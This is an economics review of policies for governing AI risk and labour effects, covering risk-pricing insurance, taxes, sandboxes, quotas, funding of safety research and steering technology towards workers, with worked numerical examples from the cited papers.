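In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a scheme that would charge developers for risk and pay for research. The state would act as insurer of last resort, covering disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee before each training run. A developer worth $50 billion whose system had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm would owe $10 billion in advance, so it could not escape the charge by going bankrupt afterwards. Since no government could pay out after human extinction, the fee for that risk is in effect a Pigouvian tax.

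A government agency would estimate how bad each disaster would be, and experts, including developers, would estimate its probability in a survey. Respondents would give their own answer and predict everyone else's. An answer would earn a bonus if it turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so respondents can expect to earn more by answering honestly, as long as most others do too. A developer would still gain by understating its own risk, so Trout suggests that the agency ignore a developer's answer when calculating that developer's fee. Developers would still be tempted to exaggerate their rivals' risks, so he relies on independent experts to make up most of the panel.

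Part of the fees would then go to safety research. Developers would contribute to projects they liked, and the government would add money under a formula called quadratic financing, which makes a project's total funding equal to the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

In the five-firm example, each firm needs to give only 1.2 for the total to reach 30, so the firms pay 6 and the government pays 24. A firm that dropped out would save 1.2 but leave the project short of 30, and would lose a result worth 10.

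The same payments would also fund a project that cost 30 but was worth only 2 to each firm, or 10 in all. In theory the formula gives the right amount for projects that can grow a dollar at a time, but it can go wrong when a project is all or nothing. The formula is also open to fraud, because one firm posing as five could get 30 of research for 6. Trout would guard against fraud and collusion, and calls for more tests of both the survey method and the formula.

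Under this scheme, developers have a reason to fund research that protects outsiders, because it lowers the fees developers pay. Developers choose the projects, but the government decides which dangers affect the fees, since it writes the survey questions and puts a value on each disaster. If the survey left out the risk of AI systems helping to overthrow a government, no developer would pay for that risk or have any reason to fund research on it.

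### When firms and donors pay anyway

Firms, clubs and philanthropists sometimes supply public goods without these mechanisms. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that safety work spreads through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He says that rivals can adopt the safety methods his company publishes, and that good practices attract staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice.

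A firm gets a private return on research it gives away when recruits and customers reward it for that work. But they can reward only what they can see, so the incentive is weaker for safeguards that a company has to keep secret. Amodei also acknowledges that competition drives a race to the bottom, and his company has an interest in his account of whether the incentive outweighs that pressure.

Software security is a more concrete example. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says security teams used Claude, its AI model, to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, including open-source code that anyone may use for free. Much of the internet runs on that code, so people who never paid Anthropic benefit from the repairs. Private organisations have also coordinated such work through a club, Project Glasswing, without a government in charge.

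Someone still has to repair the flaws once they are found. Anthropic can use the discoveries to advertise its model, but open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, get little from repairing code that others use for free.

Philanthropists can pay for work that no customer wants. Stan reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated rogue AI agents at OpenAI, runs on a $36 million grant. Coefficient Giving, which supports Redwood, provided nearly three-quarters of the 2025 giving in a funder bulletin. Its staff therefore have a large say in which safety research happens outside companies and governments.

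Much of this money also depends on the value of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and many prospective donors work for the leading laboratories. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) suspects that other large funders are heavily invested in AI too, and asks what would happen if AI companies lost 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person he consulted replied that safety funding might then matter much less. That would be true if a crash stopped dangerous research, but not if governments or surviving companies continued it after the donors' money had gone.

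## Tax, delay or ban when harm is uncertain and hard to undo

Firms may come to depend on a technology before safety research reveals that it is dangerous. Taxes, damages and insurance fees are based on an estimate of the harm, and Acemoglu's formula for the best mix of technologies also treats the harm as known. A government that can't yet tell whether a technology will do harm can instead make some or all firms wait until it knows more. The drawback is that people go without whatever the technology would have produced in the meantime.

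### When a sector should switch

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out how long to wait before adopting a new technology. In their model, every sector of the economy starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful, and if it is, a disaster will reveal this at an unpredictable time. Sectors using it would then want to switch back, but some couldn't. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models were harming students' learning.

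Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that the technology is harmful. In Acemoglu and Lensman's main example, this probability starts at 20 per cent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. If the technology is harmful, the disaster has about a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year. After 30 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is harmful falls to 5.3 per cent, and after 40 years to 3.3 per cent.

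The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, and they start out equally good. By year 30, a sector that would produce 100 with the old technology can produce 120 with the new one, so it gains 20 a year by switching. Half of all sectors can't switch back after a disaster, so the chance that a sector gets stuck in the coming year is 5.3 per cent × 5 per cent × 50 per cent, or 0.13 per cent.

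A stuck sector permanently loses the old technology's output, worth 5,000 at a discount rate of 4 per cent, and also suffers the damage. If the damage is twice what the sector produces, the excess of damage over output is 120 a year and rising, worth about 8,550 today. Multiplying the total of 13,550 by 0.13 per cent gives an expected loss of 18, slightly less than the gain of 20, so the sector should switch. If the damage is three times output, the expected loss is 29 and the sector should wait.

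The general rule gives the break-even level of damage, L:

(L − α)/(ρ − gN) = (α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − gO)

Sectors with damage below L should switch. The new technology's output, on the same scale as damage, is α (1 in the example), and the old technology's quality is e^(−q) times the new one's. The probability that the new technology is harmful is μ, the yearly chance of disaster if it is harmful is λ, and the chance of getting stuck is η. The discount rate is ρ, and the growth rates of the new and old technologies are gN and gO.

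The first term on the right is the yearly gain from switching divided by the yearly chance of getting stuck, which gives the largest loss worth risking. The second term is the part of that loss that comes from giving up the old technology. Subtracting it gives the largest net damage worth risking in a sector.

In year 30, L is 2.16. Damage in the example is distributed evenly across sectors between one and five times output, so 29 per cent of sectors should have switched by then. By year 40, L is 4.10 and the share is 78 per cent.

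### Faster progress, slower adoption

The table repeats this calculation for a technology that improves by 3.8 per cent a year. It also covers a market where firms bear only the square root of the damage, so a firm in a sector where damage is four times output bears damage of twice its output.

| Share of sectors using the new technology | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 40 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
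| Best, 2.6% growth | 3% | 29% | 78% | 100% |
| Best, 3.8% growth | 5% | 14% | 30% | 58% |
| Market, 2.6% growth | 7% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Market, 3.8% growth | 12% | 37% | 97% | 100% |

After about year 22, the better technology should spread more slowly, because damage in the model grows with the technology's power. By year 30, the technology offers a sector a gain of 72 a year instead of 20, but the expected loss is 120. The loss is this large because damage that grows at 3.8 per cent hardly shrinks when discounted at 4 per cent, so getting stuck with damage of twice output means a loss of about 90,800 instead of 13,550. Delay also sacrifices relatively little, because most of the value of such a fast-growing technology lies in the distant future, and society still gets that value if it starts a few years late.

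This paradox depends heavily on the discount rate being close to the growth rate. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and everything else unchanged, 89 per cent of sectors should use the faster technology by year 30, compared with 58 per cent for the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that adoption falls towards zero as growth approaches the discount rate, but neither technology's growth rate is close enough to 5 per cent for this to matter.

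They also keep the discount rate fixed however fast the economy is likely to grow, because they assume that an extra dollar is worth as much to rich people as to poor ones. Under the Ramsey rule, expected growth raises the discount rate. If it did so one for one, the gap between the two would not narrow and the main reason for the paradox would disappear. (People who value money less as they get richer would also fear a disaster more, which is a separate reason for caution.)

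The other crucial assumption is that damage grows with the technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), the paradox reverses if damage stays constant or is smaller than the sector's output. They argue that most feared harms of AI do grow with its abilities, since a model that writes better also writes better disinformation. That seems right for deliberate misuse but is less obvious for accidents, which could become rarer as systems improve.

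The case against leaving adoption to the market holds even without the paradox. With growth of 2.6 per cent, 92 per cent of sectors have switched by year 30, more than three times the optimal share. This happens even though firms bear a fairly large share of the damage they do, at least 45 per cent. If each firm expected to bear damage equal only to its own output, all would switch in about year 18.

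### Taxes and sandboxes

A tax on using the new technology can make firms account for expected damage they would otherwise ignore, if the government sets it separately for each sector. The right tax equals that expected damage, so it is higher where switching back is harder. If damage is four times output, firms bear half of it and growth is 2.6 per cent, the tax starts at 71 per cent of the sector's output from the new technology and falls to 19 per cent by year 30. Firms pay the tax before any disaster, as with Trout's proposed insurance fee.

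The tax falls because each year without a disaster reduces the estimated probability of one faster than the technology's growth raises the potential damage. If people learned about the danger more slowly than the technology grew, the tax would have to keep rising.

A single tax rate for all sectors is simpler, but it can only delay firms, not change the order in which they switch. Firms that bear the least damage always switch first. A hospital might bear most of the harm from a faulty diagnostic system, because patients sue, while a social media company bears almost none of the harm from disinformation. A tax high enough to hold back the social media company would hold back the hospital too. A uniform tax reaches the best outcome only if firms bear the most damage in the sectors that are most harmful to society. If the order is exactly reversed, the best uniform tax delays every sector until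 the same date.

A regulatory sandbox can change the order in which sectors adopt a technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's version, sectors with damage below some threshold may use the technology freely, and the others have to wait until a set date. They prove that some sandbox always improves on an unregulated market if firms bear less than the full damage, and that combining it with a uniform tax works better still. A sandbox should also steer research toward low-risk uses through the market-size effect, because inventors who work on those uses can sell straight away.

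The regulator has to know roughly which uses are dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is realistic, and point to the European Union's AI Act, which applies stricter rules to uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. But a list of risky sectors is less useful for a system that can move between them. A general-purpose agent sold as an office assistant, for example, might turn out to be good at hacking power companies.

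### Harms that appear only in use

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. The Toronto economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning. He contrasts it with learning by doing, where harm appears only once people use the technology. Laboratory tests work fairly well for drugs and building materials, but less well when harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm, for instance, may seem harmless at first and change behaviour only later.

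Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 35 per cent chance that it also causes damage of 3 in each. On average it loses 0.05 a period, so nobody should use it if no one can learn more about the harm. Suppose also, as Gans assumes, that the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses the technology.

If users can switch back, the whole economy should adopt it at once. It loses 0.05 on average in the first period, but everyone then knows the truth, and there is a 65 per cent chance of gaining 1 in the second. If users can't switch back, adopting it everywhere loses 0.1 on average. The best plan is then to start with about 46 per cent of the economy and expand only if no harm appears. (Gans's printed formulas for these cases contain algebraic slips, so these figures come directly from his assumptions.)

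Governments have sometimes reversed the adoption of a harmful technology. They forced industry to give up leaded petrol and the chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators after the harm became clear, although the substitutes cost more at the time. But people can learn about a technology's dangers in time by using it only if harm appears early and on a small scale. They would learn too late if the first sign of danger were the catastrophe itself.

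### Improving a harmful technology

A government could also pay for an alternative in case the leading technology turns out badly. In nuclear power, for example, heavy-water reactors had lower running costs at first and were probably safer, but the light-water design was chosen for submarines and companies then developed it for power stations. Other designs fell so far behind that switching became expensive. Gans's paper on learning recommends supporting several AI designs for this reason.

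Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that it can be better to put more research into the leading technology even after it has proved harmful. His model has two technologies, and each successful round of research adds the same amount to a technology's value. If that amount is 10 and the harm is 15, a harmful technology is worth 10 − 15 = −5 after one success, and nobody should use it. After a second success, it is worth 20 − 15 = 5.

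Now suppose technology A has had one success and is known to be harmful, while technology B has had none and has a 40 per cent chance of being harmful. A success on B would be worth 10 − 6 = 4 on average, less than the 5 from another success on A, so more scientists should work on A. If B had only a 20 per cent chance of being harmful, a success on it would be worth 7 on average, and more scientists should work on B.

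Gans then compares four policies. A ban on research into A does worst, because firms keep using the version worth −5 and nobody can improve it. A ban on using A avoids that loss, but scientists then have no reason to develop the version worth 5. A tax of 15 keeps the version worth −5 off the market and allows the one worth 5. Liability does at least as well as the tax, because it also makes firms consider the harm B might do.

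Several assumptions favour this ranking. Gans assumes that the government never lifts a ban, even once the technology's benefits outweigh its harm. A temporary ban would give scientists a reason to keep improving the technology. He also assumes that officials can tax only proven harm. Using a specific formula for the probability that research succeeds, he shows that a tax on expected harm would produce the best outcome, so liability has an advantage only where governments won't tax unproven harm.

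Above all, the harm in Gans's main model is never more than the value of a technology after two successes. If the harm were 1,000 instead of 15, no version would be worth using, and Gans accepts that this strengthens the case for bans. Liability would also stop working, because a firm that could lose only the 20 it gained would be unable to pay for the harm.

The argument for more research into a harmful technology also assumes that the harm stays constant as the technology improves. If the harm were always one and a half times the technology's value, a second success would turn a loss of 5 into a loss of 10. Gans therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mostly because they make opposite assumptions about how harm grows, and neither paper includes measurements that would show which assumption is right.

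### Prices against quantities

Economists had compared taxes with limits long before anyone applied the question to AI. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman complained that economists preferred to control things by price although their own theory gave little support for this. He pointed out that companies almost never use prices to run their own departments. With perfect information, a tax and a limit can achieve the same result, so one can be better than the other only when the government lacks information.

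One of his examples is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of flights. The government could offer a price for each flight, and the airlines that could fly most cheaply would do the work. But it would not know how many planes they would send, and too few would be disastrous. Ordering the airlines to supply the planes is clearly better, even though it is less efficient.

Suppose a lake can absorb 100 tons of waste a year, but all the fish die if it receives more. A limit of 100 tons protects them, while a tax of $50 a ton might lead factories to release 80 tons or 120, depending on cleaning costs that the government doesn't know. But if, however much waste there is, every ton does $50 of harm, the tax gives the right result whatever cleaning costs, and a limit is right only by luck. Weitzman's general rule is that a price works better than a limit when the cost of cutting back rises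 more steeply than the harm avoided, and worse when the reverse is true.

Uncertainty about how bad the harm is does not by itself favour a limit over a tax. Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, notes that it does not affect Weitzman's comparison of the two. Neither a fixed tax nor a fixed limit makes firms respond to the true harm, so misjudging that harm causes the same loss on average under both.

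Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, extends the rule to governments whose pollution affects each other, and finds that each chooses according to its own costs and benefits. This could be a problem for a technology with worldwide risks. For a country that suffers only a tenth of the harm, that harm rises only a tenth as steeply, so the country may prefer a tax where a limit would be better for the world.

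Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman considered only taxes with a fixed rate. The government could instead charge almost nothing for the first 100 tons and a great deal for the next. A limit is an extreme version of such a tax, with a rate of zero up to the limit and an infinite rate beyond it. They prove that when the harm is uncertain, a tax equal to the expected harm at each level of pollution does better than any limit. Even a fixed rate can be changed if firms' responses show that it was wrong.

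This answer is strong in principle, but changing the rate later doesn't help with irreversible damage. Kaplow and Shavell also assume that the firm knows more than the government about its own costs but not about the danger, whereas an AI developer may know more about both.

### When the developer knows more

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a developer that privately learns about a technology's harms as it develops it. The regulator knows neither what the developer has learned nor how fast it learns, and research can't be undone. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the rule with the best worst-case result is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax as development proceeds, and a quota beyond which development must stop.

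In an invented example, each step of development gains the developer 1 if the technology is safe and loses it 1 if it is harmful. A harmful technology also does society damage equal to a tenth of the square of the number of steps. If the technology has a 60 per cent chance of being safe, the developer expects to gain 0.2 a step, so it never wants to stop. Society's expected net benefit is highest at 2.5 steps, falls to zero at five and is minus 380 at a hundred.

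A tax of 0.25 a step would stop the developer at first. But once the developer believed that the chance of safety was more than 62.5 per cent, it would start again and continue without limit, although society would still face more than a one in three chance of severe harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism and show that it can lead to unlimited losses under a constant tax rate. A quota prevents these losses, as would a tax that rose steeply enough.

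The recommended policy does not tax steps taken before the developer reaches the quota, because a tax might make the developer stop when continuing would be good for society. Without a tax, the developer stops early only if it has learned something bad enough that the regulator would also want it to stop. In the example, a regulator that gave no weight to fee revenue would set the quota at 2.5 steps, while one that valued revenue as much as other benefits would set it at five steps and charge a fee of 1.

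The result challenges Acemoglu and Lensman's use of long periods without disaster as evidence of safety. That inference works in their model because everyone knows how quickly a hidden danger would show itself. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's worst case, the same absence of disaster makes a developer just confident enough to continue. A regulator that can't tell which situation it faces has a good reason to set a limit, though planning for the worst case gives up benefits whenever the developer's optimism is justified.

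Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their quota to the sandboxes that regulators already use, which differ from Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox. Britain's financial regulator described a sandbox in 2015 as a "safe space" where firms could test products without immediately facing all the usual rules. By 2020 more than 50 jurisdictions had sandboxes for financial technology, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. Many of these schemes mainly relax existing rules for small trials, while the quota would also restrict firms that want to go further.

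### Which facts favour a price and which a limit

The table lists the facts that matter most for a government choosing between the two.

| Question about the technology | A price works better if | A limit works better if |
|---|---|---|
| How large could the harm be? | The developer or its insurer could pay for it | Nobody could pay for it |
| How does harm grow with use? | Each further use adds about the same harm | Harm jumps when use or ability passes some point |
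| Does harm grow as the technology improves? | No, so a better version may be worth its harm | Yes, at least as fast as the benefits |
| Could the government correct a mistake? | Yes, because users can switch back | No |
| Who knows most about the harm? | The government knows as much as the developer | The developer knows much more |

A tax can account for irreversibility, as Acemoglu and Lensman's sector taxes do by rising with the chance that a sector can't stop using the technology. But when the government is also unsure of the right tax, irreversibility favours a limit, because the government can't repair the damage from setting the tax too low.

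A coding assistant used inside a bank fits the middle column on almost every row. The bank can usually measure its losses, sue the supplier and go back to the old software. Publishing a powerful model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) fits the last column much better, because nobody can recall the copies. A tax might still discourage publication, but a developer that published anyway could not undo it if the government later raised the rate.

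Many uses of AI fall in between, and a government can combine the two approaches by capping how far a technology may spread or develop and charging for harm below the cap. How it should raise the cap depends on how it can learn about the danger. If tests can reveal the danger, the government can keep the cap low until the results arrive. If only use can reveal it, the government has to allow some use, preferably where people can still switch back.

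Koh and Sanguanmoo find that the regulator should adjust the quota based on what it learns itself, not on what the developer reports. A regulator that relied on developers' reports would tend to raise the quota whenever developers were optimistic, which is the situation the quota is meant to guard against. Bills now before Congress would create a power to block dangerous models, but that power would therefore be much less useful without staff who can test the models.

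## Steering AI towards workers, and the objection from knowledge

A tax or quota on a dangerous technology protects people from accidents and misuse. But a technology that works as its makers intended can still leave many people poorer by making their skills less valuable. Some economists want governments to steer AI towards uses that raise the demand for workers. Others reply that no official can know in advance which uses those are.

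### Whose gains the market counts

Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz developed the theory in successive versions of one paper. The 2021 version, *Steering Technological Progress*, shows that competitive firms choose technologies efficiently, meaning that no other choice could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

An efficient choice of technology can still be a bad one. Suppose a worker earns $25,000 a year and a firm's owner earns $100,000. Technology A would raise the owner's income by $2,000 and cut the worker's by $600, while technology B would raise both incomes by $500. Competitive firms choose A because it adds $1,400 to total output, while B adds $1,000. Both choices are efficient, since neither is better for both people. But if a dollar is worth four times as much to the worker, her loss under A outweighs the owner's gain, and B is much better.

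Firms count every dollar equally, whoever receives it. Korinek and Stiglitz show that this has the same result as maximising a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with more weight on people to whom an extra dollar means less. If doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them, an owner with four times a worker's income gets four times the weight.

Korinek and Stiglitz compare the market with a planner who can choose the technology but can't move money between people. She adjusts the technology until a small further change would satisfy

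Σ θᵢ × uᵢ′ × Δyᵢ = 0

Here Δyᵢ is the effect of the change on person i's income, uᵢ′ is the value of an extra dollar to that person, and θᵢ is the weight the planner gives to that person's welfare. Gains and losses cancel out once the planner weights them by need. A government could reach the same result by taxing technologies that mostly benefit the rich and subsidising those that mostly benefit the poor.

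Their model of automation shows how much this might reduce output. Suppose the market would automate 40 per cent of tasks and give the owners of machines 40 per cent of all income, but the planner gives the owners' welfare a weight of only 20 per cent. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, the planner automates about 30 per cent of tasks. Output is then 2.3 per cent lower, workers' income is 15 per cent higher and owners' income is 28 per cent lower. The loss of output is small because output changes little near its maximum.

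### Steering or redistribution

In the first example, a government that can move money between people does better to allow technology A and transfer $1,100 from the owner to the worker. The worker then gains $500, as she would under B, and the owner gains $900. When transfers cost nothing, the government has no reason to give up output by steering.

In practice, transfers have costs, such as administration and people working less to avoid tax. If more than about 27 cents of every dollar collected is lost, giving the worker her $1,100 costs the owner more than $1,500, and he would have done better under B. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) add such costs to the model. Their planner gives up output until the last dollar of output lost saves only a dollar in transfer costs. Steering is therefore worth more where safety nets are weak.

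Politics may also obstruct transfers. Stiglitz fears that AI will worsen political as well as economic inequality, according to Fortune (2026), which would leave the people who most need transfers with less power to obtain them. The money needn't all come from the owners of capital, however. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models a tax on workers whose wages rise because of AI, with the revenue compensating workers whom AI can replace. The tax starts at zero and increases as the wages of replaceable workers fall.

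Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering becomes more valuable as technology reduces the value of labour, but only up to a point. As wages fall, workers need each extra dollar more, but steering adds fewer dollars to their pay. In an invented example, steering raises wages by a tenth, everyone has another $10,000 of income, and the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of income. The benefit of steering then grows until wages fall to about $10,000, and shrinks if they fall further.

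| Wage before steering | Gain from steering | Value of each dollar | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $4,000 | 1 | 1 |
| $10,000 | $1,000 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| $1,000 | $100 | 20.7 | 0.5 |

(The last two columns are relative to the first row.) At a wage of $1,000, a government would do far more good by sending people money. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that policy should then shift towards redistribution, and that any remaining steering should aim at human well-being instead of productivity. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek recommends steering now to gain time to build new systems of income. One of his suggestions is a universal payment that starts small and grows with non-labour income.

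### Which technologies help workers

Making workers more productive doesn't necessarily raise their pay. If a new tool lets electricians wire houses twice as fast, but customers want only a fifth more wiring, there will be less work for electricians. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, therefore classify technologies by their effect on the value of expertise, meaning specialised know-how that is useful and scarce. Air traffic controllers and school crossing guards both direct traffic, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days.

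| Kind of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Good for workers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down | Unclear |
| Automating | A robot installs the cable | Down | No |
| Task-creating | Fibre optics, which need skilled installers | Up | Yes |
| Expertise-levelling | A fingertip sensor lets a technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory | Up for newcomers, often down for others | Unclear |

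They consider only the creation of new tasks unambiguously good for workers, because it adds demand for expertise without making anyone else's expertise less scarce. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks don't always go to the people who lost the old ones. After 1980, automation mostly displaced factory and office workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs.

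Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives such detailed instructions that an untrained person can do the repairs, so airlines no longer need to pay for skill. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, but it also lets beginners compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a field with almost no existing workers to undercut. Only the third is clearly good for workers, and Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such cases may be rare.

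Their real examples are mostly closer to the second tool. The French company Schneider Electric has an AI assistant that reportedly halves the time engineers need to write maintenance reports. A Chinese delivery platform added a program that converts between speech and text so that riders with impaired hearing could phone customers. These riders had received worse reviews than others, and the program closed the gap.

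It may be hard to tell from the technology alone whether a tool will be good for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss two tools that they guess use much the same technology. Empowerment Companion guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results by camera, while Amazon's Flex app supervises delivery drivers and can dismiss them. They consider Empowerment Companion potentially good for workers because it is meant to support their independence, but not Flex, because it is meant to control them. They can't say whether employers will eventually use Empowerment Companion for control too.

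### Why firms might automate too much

Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why firms may prefer automation even if tools that help workers also raise output. The clearest is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns $60,000 and her next-best job would pay $45,000, which is also what she would produce there. A firm that replaces her with a machine costing $55,000 saves $5,000. Society spends $55,000 to free labour worth $45,000 elsewhere, so it loses $10,000.

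Acemoglu uses the term "so-so technologies" for those that displace workers without raising productivity much. The usual example is the supermarket self-checkout, where customers do the cashier's work. When a machine costs far less than the worker it replaces, the savings can lower prices or pay for expansion, which creates jobs elsewhere. A so-so technology saves too little to do this. The machine in the example is worse because it reduces total output.

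The other reasons concern developers. Leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation, and start-ups build what those companies or their customers will buy. Many computer scientists also see the field's highest goal as building machines that outperform people at everything. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that there are no authoritative estimates of how AI investment is split between automation and tools for workers. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, another version of the paper, says in its abstract only that these failures "may lead to underinvestment".

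They propose nine policies:

1. use public spending on health care and education to promote tools that help staff;
2. hire AI experts into government;
3. fund research on how people and AI can work together;
4. award public money through competitions instead of detailed specifications;
5. tax labour and machines more equally;
6. enforce competition law against dominant technology firms;
7. give workers a say in how employers use AI;
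8. protect people whose work or expertise companies use to train AI;
9. loosen licensing rules, so that nurses with better tools, for example, can do some of what doctors do now.

The economist Joshua Gans finds this programme confused. He points out that expanding workers' abilities usually makes those abilities less scarce, while higher pay for expertise usually depends on scarcity. Education also makes expertise less scarce. Universal literacy ended the premium that scribes could charge, yet nobody calls it bad for workers. Gans also objects that most of the nine policies have no obvious connection to any market failure.

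His point about literacy is good and shows that "unclear" in the table can cover some of the best technologies ever invented. He is only partly right about market failure. The gap between a worker's wage and what she could earn elsewhere is a definite distortion that encourages automation, and taxing labour less would reduce that incentive. Hiring AI experts and loosening licensing rules have other justifications, but neither addresses the gap.

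### What officials would have to know

In its essay *AI*, the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American research organisation, argues against steering. To act against so-so technologies, officials would have to predict whether a tool will help workers or replace them, and the same tool can do both. One employee might use AI to correct a brochure, while another has it produce the whole brochure and moves on to other work.

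Navigation software shows how hard this is even in hindsight. In a presentation, Korinek and Stiglitz (2022) contrasted Google Maps, which helps drivers, with Waymo, whose cars need no driver. But navigation software also let ride-hailing companies hire people who didn't know the streets. Acemoglu and colleagues say ride-hailing was not good for workers in their sense. American taxi drivers and chauffeurs earned 67 per cent of the average income in 2000 and 55 per cent in 2018. Yet their number rose from about 289,000 to 780,000, so many people evidently preferred the work to what they had before. (The paper's main text gives this rise as around 60 per cent, but the figures in its notes imply 170 per cent.) An official in 2005 would have had to foresee all this and decide whether the newcomers' gains outweighed the existing drivers' losses.

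Officials would also have to predict how a tool would affect productivity, which economists struggle to measure even afterwards. They would have to trace that effect through suppliers and customers too, because a firm that automates may cut prices, sell more and hire more people, or the new jobs may appear in another industry.

The hardest thing to predict is what later inventors will do with a technology. Theodore Maiman, who built the first laser, said in 1964 that it was "a solution seeking a problem". Lasers now read barcodes, carry telephone calls and perform surgery. Research on repeated DNA sequences in bacteria led to the gene-editing method CRISPR. If a government had discouraged early work on either because it seemed to have little use, nobody would have known what was lost.

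Even if officials could solve all these problems, they would still face EIG's last objection, regulatory capture, which happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and they know more about those models than any ministry does. If a regulator required every developer to prove that its product complements workers, a large company could hire a department to write the reports, while a start-up might give up. A vaguer standard would give a large company more room to argue for a version that suits it.

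This danger depends on how much discretion officials have. Companies can lobby over a cut in payroll tax, but once it is law, no official has to decide which products qualify. EIG itself does not object to government research grants, on the grounds that the people who award them don't try to predict effects on jobs. That makes grants easier to administer, but they still favour some technologies over others.

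### The telephone operators

EIG's main historical case is the automation of telephone exchanges, one of the largest automation projects in modern history. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross 2024) studies its effects on young American women, for whom operating a switchboard was among the most common jobs. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in more than half of the American network. Cities changed over at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross could compare those that had automated with those that had not.

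After a city switched, the number of young women working there as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 per cent. This eliminated about 2 per cent of all jobs held by young women, according to Broadstreet's *Adjusting to Automation*. But women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to have jobs as those before them, because clerical and service work grew. Ten years after the switch, however, women who had been operators at the time were more likely than similar women in other cities to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

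EIG concludes that the government was right not to interfere but should have helped the operators. Its reason for not interfering is that mechanical switches led to the digital ones behind modern telecommunications. It favours policies that would be useful whether or not AI disrupts the labour market. Tawil (2026) also argues in *The AI Labor Debate* that governments can start to act without knowing which forecast about jobs is right.

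The evidence supports helping displaced workers, but it is a weaker guide to the effects of AI. Automation removed one occupation, city by city, over two decades, while offices were hiring typists and secretaries. If AI took over clerical work, customer service and programming at the same time, displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move into.

EIG's disagreement with Korinek and Stiglitz is also smaller than it seems. Korinek and Stiglitz recommend transfers instead of steering wherever transfers work well, and EIG's advice assumes that transfers can work well. The United States had no national unemployment insurance in the 1920s, so the operators would have been a good example of people a safety net failed to reach.

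A temporary tax is another possibility. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2020), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, find that a government should tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working. Once they have retired, the best tax is zero. This fits the telephone case, in which automation harmed existing operators but not later generations. Such a tax would slow automation for a while without requiring anyone to judge how valuable automation will ultimately be.

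### The record of industrial policy

Governments have long tried to choose promising industries, with mixed results. Acemoglu cites reviews that describe many failures to pick winners. A famous American failure is Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011 after the government guaranteed $535 million of its loans. But the government also lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it in 2013 and became one of the world's most valuable car makers. A government programme, like a venture capital fund, can succeed overall even if a few of its investments fail.

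Acemoglu finds the evidence of success convincing where governments supported broad sectors, as in South Korea and Finland. In the 1970s South Korea directed cheap credit to industries such as steel, shipbuilding and machinery. After the Second World War Finland had to pay reparations to the Soviet Union, largely in ships and machinery, and built up its metal industry to do so. The Soviet Union chose the goods for its own purposes, so the policy worked even though nobody had forecast which industry would be best for Finland. But both countries were adopting technologies that already existed elsewhere, which is easier than choosing among technologies still being invented.

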